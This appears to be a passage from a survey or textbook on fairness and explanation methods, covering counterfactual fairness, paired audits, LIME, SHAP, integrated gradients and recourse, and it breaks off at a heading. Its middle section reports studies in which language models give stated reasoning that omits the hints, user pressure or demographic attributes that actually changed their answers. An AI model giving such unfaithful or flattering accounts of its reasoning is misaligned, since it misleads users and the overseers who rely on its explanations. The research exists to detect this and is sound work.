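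For the woman from B who lives in the south, the test compares her with someone from A who also lives in the south. A regulator might prefer to compare her with the person she would have been as a member of A, who might well live in the north. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turn that comparison into a definition. A decision is counterfactually fair to someone if its probability would have been the same had they belonged to another group, with everything that depends on the group changing accordingly. If G is the group, X the other facts about the person and Ŷ the decision, the condition is

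P(Ŷ_{G←g} = y | X = x, G = g) = P(Ŷ_{G←g′} = y | X = x, G = g)

Both sides describe the same person, whose actual group is g and whose facts are x. The subscript G←g′ means that someone sets the group to g′ from outside, as in the interventions described earlier, and lets the consequences follow. The equation must hold for every decision y and every other group g′. It applies to individuals, so favouring some people cannot make up for harming others, as it did when the lender with equal approval rates escaped notice.

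Checking the condition requires a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others and on hidden background factors. Suppose the town assigns homes using a secret number from 1 to 100 for each person. Members of A get a northern home if their number is 80 or lower, and members of B if theirs is 40 or lower, which matches the real shares of northerners in the two groups. The woman from B lives in the south, so her number must be between 41 and 100. The next step is to change her group to A but keep her number the same. If her number is between 41 and 80, she would now live in the north and get the loan. That covers 40 of her 60 possible numbers, so her chance of a loan would rise from zero to two thirds, and the lender is not counterfactually fair.

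The answer depends heavily on the assumed model. If A's northern homes went to numbers 21 to 100 instead, the shares of northerners would be unchanged, but every southerner in B would have lived in the north as a member of A, and the woman would be certain of a loan. If group did not influence address, and the two were correlated because of some earlier cause, her chance would stay at zero. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that even experimental data on every variable cannot, in general, refute such assumptions. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that anyone who applies the definition must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the real one.

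A developer who accepts a causal model can satisfy the definition most simply by using only inputs that the protected attribute does not influence. Leaving out the attribute isn't enough, and can make a fair system unfair. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents, so pricing by colour alone overcharges them. Adding race to a linear pricing model solves the problem, because the model can then separate the effect of race on colour preference from the effect of aggression.

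In a real application, attributes such as race and sex may influence every available input. Kusner and colleagues tried to predict the first-year grades of 21,790 American law students, and assumed that race and sex influenced entrance-test scores, earlier grades and first-year grades. They therefore inferred a hidden quantity, which they called knowledge, and based the prediction on that. The typical error was about 6% larger than that of a model that used every input, including race and sex. The prediction is fair only if "knowledge" is independent of race and sex, as they assumed in their causal model.

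### Which routes count

Counterfactual fairness rules out every effect of group membership on the decision, including effects through routes that may be acceptable. In a much-discussed case from the 1970s, Berkeley admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants to graduate study. The gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to departments with many applicants for few places. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, explain how Pearl's approach separates the direct effect of sex on admission from its indirect effect through the choice of department. The direct effect in the mathematics department, for example, is the difference between admissions if everyone had to apply there with forms marked "male" and admissions if everyone had to apply there with forms marked "female".

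Path-specific methods extend this to any number of paths. As Phenomenal World (2019) describes them, an analyst measures the effect of race along each path in a causal diagram and keeps only the effects along paths judged fair. The group affects the lender's decisions only through address, so the lender passes if that path is judged fair and fails if it isn't. The method can measure how much of the gap runs through address, but it takes the diagram and the judgment about that path as given.

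### Whether race can change by itself

All these methods assume that someone could change a person's race or sex and either keep everything else the same or trace exactly what else would change. The legal scholar Kohler-Hausmann (2019) rejects this assumption in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. The objection is not that experimenters lack the means, since they can change a signal of race. Eddie Murphy did so in a 1984 comedy sketch, putting on white make-up to see how New Yorkers would treat a white man.

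If slavery, segregated housing and immigration law made racial categories what they are, then race shapes how people interpret a person's other traits. Two people with identical records and different races would then differ in more than one way, because people would interpret their records differently. Bertrand and Mullainathan's results fit this description, since employers gave less credit for a stronger résumé under a Black-sounding name. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that measuring an effect of race alone cannot identify discrimination, which requires an account of what the category means in a society and a moral argument about what is fair given that meaning.

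Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make a similar argument against causal diagrams. Drawing sex and choice of department as separate boxes assumes that an intervention could change the link between them without changing anything else, a property that causal theorists call modularity. They compare sex with being Catholic. Going to Mass on Sunday is part of being Catholic, not an effect of it. If every Catholic went to a Saturday service at a temple instead, a modular diagram would treat the category "Catholic" as unchanged, which makes little sense. In their view, the fact that men are more likely to apply to study mathematics is likewise part of what sex means as a social category. A direct effect of sex that excluded such facts would leave out much of what makes sex discrimination wrong. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, similarly calls the idea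 of switching race on and off incompatible with the modern understanding of race's effects.

One reply is to make a narrower claim. Kusner and colleagues treat changing a person's race as shorthand for many smaller changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. Swapping the names on job applications changes only one aspect of race, which they call "race perception". Bertrand and Mullainathan likewise measured only the effect of how a name sounds, and they checked whether the names might also signal social class. They found little relationship between a name's callback rate and how educated the mothers of children with that name tended to be.

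This narrower reading survives the objection. Whatever race is, an employer who calls Emily and not Lakisha about equivalent résumés has responded to the name. The reading suits language models well, because a model that receives only text can respond only to such signals. How much follows from these experiments is still disputed. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes them as a widely accepted gold standard for detecting discrimination. According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), researchers on causal inference commonly equate the effect of perceived race with "disparate treatment", a legal category of discrimination, so these studies could establish or discredit claims in court. Finding that a name changes decisions is good evidence of differential treatment, but finding no change is much weaker evidence of fairness, as the lender with two neighbourhoods shows.

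### Testing the reasons a model gives

The same method can test a model's explanation of its answer. Many language models write out reasons before or with their answers, known as their stated reasoning or chain of thought. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it correctly describes what the model does. A researcher changes something in the input, sees whether the answer changes, and then checks whether the reasoning mentions what was altered. If the answer changes and the reasoning leaves out the cause, the reasoning is at best incomplete.

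*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) summarises an early demonstration by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who subtly biased prompts towards wrong answers. The models wrote detailed justifications for those answers without mentioning the bias. The paper also describes an experiment in which researchers put an answer in the prompt and asked the model to justify its choice. Models usually picked the suggested answer, often instead of the one they would otherwise have given, and almost never mentioned that the suggestion had influenced them.

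Newer "reasoning" models write out their thinking at length before the answer that users normally see, so both texts can now be checked. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced an openly downloadable reasoning model.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of influenced cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking only | 55.4% |
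| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have found the hint in about a third of these cases, compared with almost nine tenths for someone who also read the thinking. Companies that hide or summarise the thinking therefore remove much of the evidence. However, the study detected acknowledgements by keyword, and text can mention a hint without acknowledging that the model relied on it.

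*Lie to Me* (2026) sets a stricter standard. Its AI judges must decide whether the hint was a reason for the answer, and a model fails if it mentions the hint only to dismiss or check it. These definitions can give very different rates of faithfulness for the same text, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

Reasoning can also conflict with the answer in another way. In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) gave five older models 500 school mathematics problems, each with a confident but wrong answer from the user. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell by 4 percentage points from 99.4%, and GPT-3.5's fell by 8.8 points. The models frequently worked out the right answer in their reasoning, then replaced it with the user's wrong one. In those cases, the reasoning was mathematically sound but did not explain the answer the model gave.

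### A search for influences that models leave out

A planted hint tests reasoning under artificial conditions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for influences that arise naturally in hiring, lending and university admissions, without choosing them in advance. The paper calls an influence an "unverbalized bias" if it consistently shifts a model's decisions in one direction and the model rarely cites it as a reason. "Bias" again means a systematic shift, whether fair or not.

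Their procedure is automatic and treats the tested model as a black box. It sorts the applications into ten clusters of similar text and takes three from each. A language model reads those 30 applications, without the tested model's answers, and proposes attributes that might sway a biased person, such as gender or tone. Another language model writes two versions of each application, one with more of the attribute and one with less or with its opposite. A third rates a sample of the pairs from 1 to 5 for how cleanly they isolate the attribute. The procedure drops an attribute if fewer than three quarters of its rated pairs score 4 or 5, which removed 235 of 556 attributes.

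The tested model then decides on the original applications. The procedure drops any attribute that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of its responses, because its use isn't hidden. The remaining attributes go through paired tests, starting with about 200 applications and doubling the number at each stage. A fourth language model checks the reasoning in every pair where the decision flipped, and the procedure again drops any attribute that the tested model cites more than 30% of the time.

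Arcuschin and colleagues use McNemar's test to check whether the remaining effects are real, and divide the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of attributes tested. Without this adjustment, anyone who tests 100 irrelevant attributes should expect about five false alarms. The split of 40 flips to 15 in the earlier example would pass if the attribute were one of 50 tested, but fail if it were one of 100. They require even stronger evidence at the early stages, and stop testing an attribute once its chance of reaching significance falls below 1%.

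The study applied this procedure to seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. The models judged 1,336 résumés for a software job, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. In total, the procedure found 52 unverbalized biases, which shifted approval rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points, with an average of 3.4. A few of them are shown here.

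| Model and task | Change that raised approval | Rise, in points | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority rather than majority ethnicity | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority rather than majority religion | 3.7 | 12.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B, loans | Formal rather than casual language | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, admissions | Female rather than male | 4.3 | 10.9% |
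| QwQ-32B, hiring | Fluent Spanish added | 4.0 | 11.8% |

In the religion test, the two versions of each application differed in a sentence about the applicant's affiliation. Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage points more often, a difference that chance would produce less than once in a million tests. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision changed between versions. In one pair, it rejected one version, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying that good creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio.

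Another pair involved a 55-year-old janitor with a stated income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income "exceptionally high for a janitor", raised the possibility of fraud and rejected the application. When it described him as African American, the model called the same figure "a strong income level" and approved it. Each response, read alone, gives a plausible reason for the decision. The problem is visible only when the two are compared, and a single pair could differ by chance, so the conclusion depends on the count across all the pairs.

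Seventeen of the 52 effects have 95% intervals that include zero, which seems to conflict with their passing a strict test. This is probably because the interval formula treats the two versions as separate samples, which makes the intervals much wider than necessary, as the earlier example showed.

Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. This is the opposite of what Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers in 2001 and 2002. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that training meant to prevent discrimination may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this. Their hiring effects are smaller than the 6 to 12 points that Karvonen and Marks found by hand on the same résumés.

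The procedure is designed to exclude attributes that models cite, so it usually leaves out the largest effects. Moving a job applicant's address close to the employer raised approval by 20 points, and the model always discussed location when its decision flipped. An attribute can also influence decisions without being cited in one task but be cited in another. Good English helped loan applicants with three of the models without being cited, while in a hiring test it raised approval by 21.5 points and the model cited it in 79% of its responses.

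Studies differ on whether reasoning models, which write much more, leave out less of what influences their decisions. Chua and Evans (2025), cited by Arcuschin and colleagues, found that reasoning models acknowledged artificial cues 59% of the time, compared with 7% for other models. Arcuschin and colleagues found little difference between QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and a conventional model built on the same base. Each cited about 97% of the attributes that significantly affected its loan decisions often enough for the procedure to exclude them, and each had three unverbalized biases left. The results may differ because an explicit hint is easier for a model to report than a preference it picked up in training. But one pair of models is weak evidence, and all seven models in Arcuschin and colleagues' study date from 2025.

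### How far to trust the automated raters

Language models did nearly all the judging in this study, and their mistakes affect the results at several points. If the first rater fails to propose an attribute, the study doesn't test it. The second rater may change more than it should when it writes the altered versions. For example, it made applicants seem older by giving them jobs from twenty years ago, which also gave them more experience, and it made a résumé longer by adding achievements. The quality check threw out both attributes, so the study has no result for either. For some attributes, no edit changes one thing alone, which is a practical counterpart to Kohler-Hausmann's objection.

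Even when an edit changes only one attribute, its effect can have more than one explanation. A preference for Spanish might be a preference for languages in general or for an ethnic group. Arcuschin and colleagues tried other languages on four models, with 200 résumés for each. Spanish raised approval by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German made little difference. This hints at an ethnic component, but none of the effects remained statistically significant after adjustment for multiple tests.

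The hardest judgement is whether a model cited an attribute as a reason or only mentioned it. Two of the researchers labelled 100 responses by hand, and the study's rater agreed with them on 84. It was wrong on about 10% of the responses they had found clear and on a third of the rest. It tended to mark an attribute as cited when they had not, so the procedure misses biases more often than it reports false ones. A test with planted biases showed the same tendency. When the researchers instructed a model to secretly favour certain applicants, the procedure caught 34 of 40 cases and missed the other six because the rater mistook related words for an admission. It correctly excluded all 40 cases in which the model was told to state its bias openly.

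This can distort comparisons between models, as it did with Grok 4.1 Fast. Grok's responses mention demographics far more often than the other models' responses do, and in loan decisions they sometimes described demographics as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The rater often counted such remarks as citations. The study found no unverbalized biases in Grok's admissions decisions, largely because the procedure had already excluded most attributes for being cited, so the result does not show that Grok treated applicants alike.

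A different rater could also change the results. Chang and Geng had two AI judges assess the same responses that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave when its answers were criticized. The weaker judge, GPT-4o, found the responses sensible, but the stronger one, GPT-5.2, found that the model gave in to pressure. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that switching to their most accurate rater would have had a limited effect, because it disagreed with the one they used on only 8 of the 100 responses.

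## Explaining a single decision from the outside

A paired test works when the auditor already suspects an attribute. The woman the lender refused may have no particular suspicion and want to know which details on her form counted against her. Post-hoc explanation methods try to answer this by varying all the inputs. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients are feature attribution methods, which give each input a number for its share in the output. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual searches only require querying the model, but integrated gradients also requires the model's gradients, which outsiders rarely have.

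### Fitting a simple model nearby

A complicated model may behave simply close to any one case. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, relies on this. It breaks the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of an email or patches of a photograph. It then makes thousands of copies with random parts missing, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. Finally, it fits a linear model, which adds up one number for each part present, to the outputs. Those numbers are the explanation. The fit makes this sum as small as possible:

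Σ_z π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here f(z) is the original model's output for the altered copy z, g(z) is the linear model's output, and D(x, z) is the distance between z and the original case x. The width σ sets how quickly the weight π falls with distance. The user also limits how many parts g may use, to keep the explanation short.

Suppose the lender adds a question about group to its form, but its rule still doesn't use the answer. LIME could replace "south" with "north" and "B" with "A" on the refused woman's form. Only the address affects the score, so the linear model subtracts 0.2 for "south" and nothing for "B".

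The width makes no difference there, but it can matter a great deal for a more complicated model. Such a model might score applicants aged 39, 40 and 41 at 0.59, 0.60 and 0.61, and applicants aged 20 and 60 at 0.80 and 0.40. If LIME fits a line to these five points for the 40-year-old, the line rises by about 0.01 per year of age with a width of 5 years, but falls by about 0.01 per year with a width of 20 years. A user could conclude that being older helps this applicant or that it hurts her, depending on a setting that may not appear in the explanation.

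Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking sources of uncertainty in its explanations. One precaution is to run LIME several times on the same case, since each run draws different altered copies of it.

### Sharing out the score

SHAP borrows from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on who else is playing. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the inputs as players and the model's output as the winnings. They showed that LIME and several other methods produce explanations of the same additive form, and that only Shapley's division meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the output, a missing input must get nothing, and an input's share must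 not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination.

For a model with n inputs, the share of input i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are known. This is the same as revealing the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in output when input i is revealed.

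Most models can't run with missing inputs, so v(S) has to be an average over possible values of those inputs. The two common methods are to average over the whole population, which ignores what the known inputs suggest about the missing ones, and to average only over people who share the known inputs.

The refused woman's case shows the difference. Her score is 0.60 and the town's average is 0.72, so SHAP divides −0.12 between her address and her group.

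| Inputs known | Average over everyone | Average over people who share the known inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Address (south) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Group (B) | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The columns differ only when the group is known and the address is missing. Averaging over everyone uses the town's overall mix of addresses and gives 0.72. Averaging over group B gives (200 × 0.8 + 300 × 0.6)/500, or 0.68.

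With two inputs there are two possible orders, each with a weight of one half. In the calculations below, the first bracket is the change when the input comes first and the second is the change when it comes last. Averaging over everyone gives

address: ½(0.60 − 0.72) + ½(0.60 − 0.72) = −0.12

group: ½(0.72 − 0.72) + ½(0.60 − 0.60) = 0

Averaging over people who share the known inputs gives

address: ½(0.60 − 0.72) + ½(0.60 − 0.68) = −0.10

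group: ½(0.68 − 0.72) + ½(0.60 − 0.60) = −0.02

Both pairs add up to −0.12 and both are correct Shapley values, but they measure different things. The population version measures how far each entry on the form moves the model's output, so group gets zero because the rule ignores it. The conditional version measures how far learning each fact about the woman changes her expected score. Learning that she belongs to B lowers it because a southern address becomes more likely. For a southerner in group A, who has the same score, the conditional version gives −0.14 for address and +0.02 for group. Anyone who took those numbers as a description of the rule would wrongly conclude that it favours A.

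Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using the conditional average, but suggested approximating it by assuming that the inputs are independent, which amounts to averaging over everyone. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation is in fact the correct quantity. They distinguish a fact about a person from the entry the program receives. Group and address may be linked in the town, but an investigator can change either entry on its own, and averaging the other inputs over the whole population gives the effect of that change. In their example, two inputs always have the same value and the program uses only one, but the conditional version gives the unused input half the credit.

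Their argument is convincing if the question is what the program does. But averaging over everyone can combine inputs that never occur together, such as a small loan with an enormous monthly repayment, and the model's behaviour on such forms may be meaningless. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) raises this objection and notes that the conditional version avoids it only by requiring another model of how the inputs are related. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that neither version is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application.

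*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another version, which sets the known inputs by intervention and lets the other inputs change in response. If group influences where people live, setting the group to B lowers the average score to 0.68. The woman's shares are again −0.10 for address and −0.02 for group, and group's entire share is an indirect effect through address. If an earlier cause produced the correlation between group and address, setting the group changes nothing, and the shares are −0.12 and 0. This version can therefore separate direct from indirect influence, but only if someone supplies the causal diagram.

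All of this assumes that the explanation uses the model's actual inputs. But a radiologist wants an explanation in terms of features like fluid in the lung, not individual pixels. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, point out that when an analyst explains a model through such higher-level features, an unrecorded feature may influence both the recorded ones and the output. The method of Janzing and colleagues can then give wrong results, even assigning a value of zero to a feature that affects the prediction.

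### Adding up gradients

For a neural network, using gradients to divide up an output takes less computation. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one input changes slightly, and a computer can calculate it for every input at once. But the gradient alone can mislead. Suppose a score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as savings go from nothing to £1,000, then stays at 1. For someone with £2,000, the gradient is zero because a slightly different balance wouldn't change the score, even though savings account for all of it.

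Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve this with integrated gradients. The user picks a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, and the method adds up the gradients along a straight line from there to the actual input x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

F is the model, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the savings example, with a baseline of zero, the gradient is 1 per £1,000 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average gradient, ½ per £1,000, multiplied by the £2,000 difference gives savings a share of 1. The shares always add up to F(x) − F(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points along the line usually approximate the integral to within 5%, and they recommend checking the sum of the approximated shares against F(x)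 − F(x′).

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when both are calculated exactly. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the actual input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the actual input. The first input is the smaller all along that line, so it gets all the credit. Shapley's method changes one input at a time and averages the results over both orders. In either order, the first change has no effect because the other input is still zero, and the second raises the output to 1, so each input gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

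They also argued that the straight line is the only path that always gives interchangeable inputs equal credit. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, though the method is still the only one to satisfy certain other sets of conditions. These proofs don't settle which baseline to use. Under the formula, any input that equals its baseline gets zero credit, so with a black baseline a black pixel never gets credit, even if the network relies on dark patches.

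### The nearest approved application

People who have been refused a loan may not care how −0.12 divides up. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose giving them a sentence such as "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." Finding the sentence means searching for the input x′ that is closest to the actual input x and has the desired output y′:

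min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises candidates whose output misses the target, and the search raises λ until the miss is small enough. The second term is a distance, for which Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all the inputs, each divided by how much that input typically varies between people (its median absolute deviation). This distance tends to favour candidates that change only a few inputs.

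The counterfactual depends on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict American law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-test score, then looked for the smallest change to each student's data that would have given an average prediction. For one Black student, an unscaled distance produced a counterfactual who was white and had earlier grades of 5.3 instead of 3.3, on a scale that normally stops at about 4. The researchers' preferred distance produced one who was white and had a test score of 33.5 instead of 28.

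The change of race is evidence that the prediction depended on race. But a counterfactual can leave race unchanged even when the prediction depends on it, because a counterfactual lists only some of the inputs on which a decision depends. The counterfactuals for white students didn't change race, although the same network was using it.

The search is short for the woman from B because the rule uses only her address. The explanation is "Had you lived in the north, you would have been approved."

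She could read that sentence in three ways. The first is as a statement about the model, which is true and which anyone with access can check by resubmitting the form. Wachter and colleagues mean only this. They compare a model's outputs to beliefs, which need not match reality. For example, someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn would accurately explain that trust by mentioning the star sign.

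She could also take it as advice, but she may not be able to afford rent in the north, and the search for the nearest approved form did not factor in rent. If the lender's form also asked about savings, paying a higher rent might reduce hers enough that she would still be refused after moving.

Or she could read it as a claim that moving would make her more likely to repay, but resubmitting a form cannot test that. Suppose southerners fall behind on repayments because the local factory pays its workers late. If she moved away but kept her job at the factory, the model would score her at 0.8 while her real chance of repaying stayed at 60%.

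### From an explanation to a plan

Algorithmic recourse refers to the actions a person can take to reverse an unfavourable decision. Early methods treated the counterfactual as the plan, so if the nearest approved applicant had a higher salary, the recommendation was to get a higher salary. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) show in *Algorithmic Recourse* why this can be poor advice.

In one example, a bank approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 has a total of $200,000, $25,000 short. Counterfactual explanations would suggest either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people in this applicant's position save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the balance. The raise adds $10,000 to the total and the savings add $15,000, which is enough for approval.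 The $25,000 raise in the first suggestion is therefore two and a half times as large as necessary.

Advice can also fail when it ignores how changing one input affects others. A counterfactual from a model of rice yields might show a higher yield for a paddy further uphill, but higher ground is colder, by about 1°C for every 100 metres, so moving the paddy may not improve the predicted yield at all. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the inputs named in a counterfactual is guaranteed to produce the predicted result only if none of them affects any other input.

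They therefore search for the cheapest set of actions instead of the nearest set of inputs:

min over A: cost(A; x), such that h(x_A) ≠ h(x)

A is a set of actions, h is the model's decision, and x_A is the person's inputs after the actions and all their consequences. Computing x_A takes three steps, as in the earlier calculation of counterfactual fairness. The applicant's balance is $2,500 more than 30% of their salary, so the first step is to record that $2,500 as a personal circumstance that stays fixed. The second step is to set the salary to $85,000, and the third is to recalculate the balance as 0.3 × $85,000 + $2,500 = $28,000.

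Someone has to know that 30%, and more generally the equations linking all the inputs, and there must be no hidden confounders. Wachter and colleagues left causal models out partly for this reason. They thought it extremely difficult for companies to build accurate ones and explain them to the public, and unnecessary for some purposes, such as helping people spot mistakes in their records. An applicant whose form has the wrong address doesn't need a causal model to spot the mistake. But advice that leaves out the causal model still relies on a causal assumption, that no input affects any other.

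Karimi and colleagues count recourse as successful when the decision changes. An applicant could change the decision without becoming more likely to repay, for instance by renting a mailbox in the north.

### Choices that change the answer

In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and ask researchers to report the choices behind their attribution scores. Counterfactual explanations also involve choices.

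| Method | What the user chooses | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | What counts as missing, the width, the number of inputs shown | What simple formula imitates the model near this case? |
| SHAP, averaging over everyone | The comparison population | How far does each entry move the output from the average? |
| SHAP, conditional | The comparison population and a model of how inputs go together | How far does learning each fact change the expected output? |
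| Integrated gradients | The baseline | How does the output build up between the baseline and this case? |
| Counterfactual explanation | The distance and which inputs may change | What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision? |

SHAP's attributions depend on the comparison population, just as those of integrated gradients depend on the baseline. If the lender compares the refused woman with the 600 approved applicants, who all score 0.8, her address gets −0.20. If it compares her with other southerners, her address gets zero, because it doesn't distinguish her from them. Both figures are valid, but a lender that wanted to play down the role of address could choose the comparison with southerners.

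Explanation methods are less reliable when inputs are correlated. *Explainability in machine learning* (Cickovic and Serafino, 2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, describes 500 simulations with 50 inputs whose contributions to the outcome were known. Cickovic and Serafino trained four kinds of model and ranked the inputs with SHAP, LIME and two other methods. When the inputs were independent, the rankings almost matched the true ranking. When the inputs were mildly correlated, at about 0.2 for a typical pair, the median agreement with the true ranking usually fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect, and in some runs important inputs ranked below unimportant ones.

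This result is a strong reason not to use the rankings to learn what drives an outcome. It is weaker evidence that the rankings misdescribe the models, because Cickovic and Serafino compared them with the formula that generated the data, not with what each trained model did. If a model had learned to rely on a variable that was only correlated with one in the formula, the rankings would match the formula less closely even if SHAP described the model perfectly.

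### When methods disagree about the same case

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They expected the methods to agree on the most important inputs, their order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome, but they accepted different numbers because LIME and SHAP use different scales. One described a refused loan where bankruptcy counted towards refusal under one method and towards approval under another.

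Krishna and colleagues ran six explanation methods on models trained on four real datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. They showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Some of these conflicts can be resolved because the methods measure different things. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) compares SHAP with a new method on a model that predicts diabetes. For one 30-year-old patient, age raises the predicted risk according to SHAP but lowers it according to the new method. SHAP measures how the model's output changes on average when the patient's age replaces other values, while the new method measures how much knowing the age should change someone's guess about the output.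 As with the two versions of SHAP for the refused woman, the signs alone don't show that either result is wrong.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree more often. Users then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### Where the methods earn their keep

The best case for these methods is debugging, where a person can recognise a mistake on sight. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, first without explanations and then with LIME highlighting the parts of each image that mattered. The number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three,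 and the number who mentioned snow as a possible factor rose from 12 to 25. The same students answered both times, so a second look at the photographs may have helped a little, but the change is large.

Sundararajan and colleagues used integrated gradients to find an accidental fault in a network that predicts how molecules behave. The method assigned identical shares of the prediction to atoms with different neighbours. They traced this to the network's design, which failed to combine information about atoms and their bonds properly.

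Cost limits which explanation methods are practical. Rawal and colleagues report that SHAP makes 500 extra queries per explanation by default and LIME makes 5,000, which is expensive when each query is a paid call to a large language model. Integrated gradients needs far fewer queries, but it requires access to the model's gradients, which most companies that sell access to such models don't provide.

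Counterfactual explanations suit people who want to challenge a decision, because they can compare the facts in the explanation with their own records. These explanations are less suited to finding bias across a whole system. Wachter and colleagues themselves think large-scale statistical analysis is probably better for that.

All of these methods can suggest hypotheses for stronger tests. An input may get a large share because the model uses it, because it is correlated with something the model uses, or because it is a suppressor variable, which helps only by cancelling noise in another input. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that explanations of sufficiently complex models can reveal nothing about the models' other predictions, but they consider this less of a problem for exploration and debugging. For example, if a conditional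 SHAP report gives the refused woman's group −0.02, the auditor could follow up with a paired test. The test would show that the rule ignores group, and the auditor would then know to look for a proxy.

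## Checking whether an explanation can be relied on

A paired test can settle one suspicion that an explanation raises, but users also need to know whether the explanation is faithful to the model. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) doubt that users can know this when the explanation is a second model that imitates the first. They argue that a perfect imitation would be a readable replacement for the original, and that any other imitation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. That seems too pessimistic about narrow explanations. "Had you lived in the north, you would have been approved" is exactly right about the lender's model, although it covers only two versions of one form. For broader explanations, there is usually no known correct answer to compare against, so users have to rely on indirect checks. A sensible first check is one that catches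 explanations unrelated to the model.

### Scrambling the model

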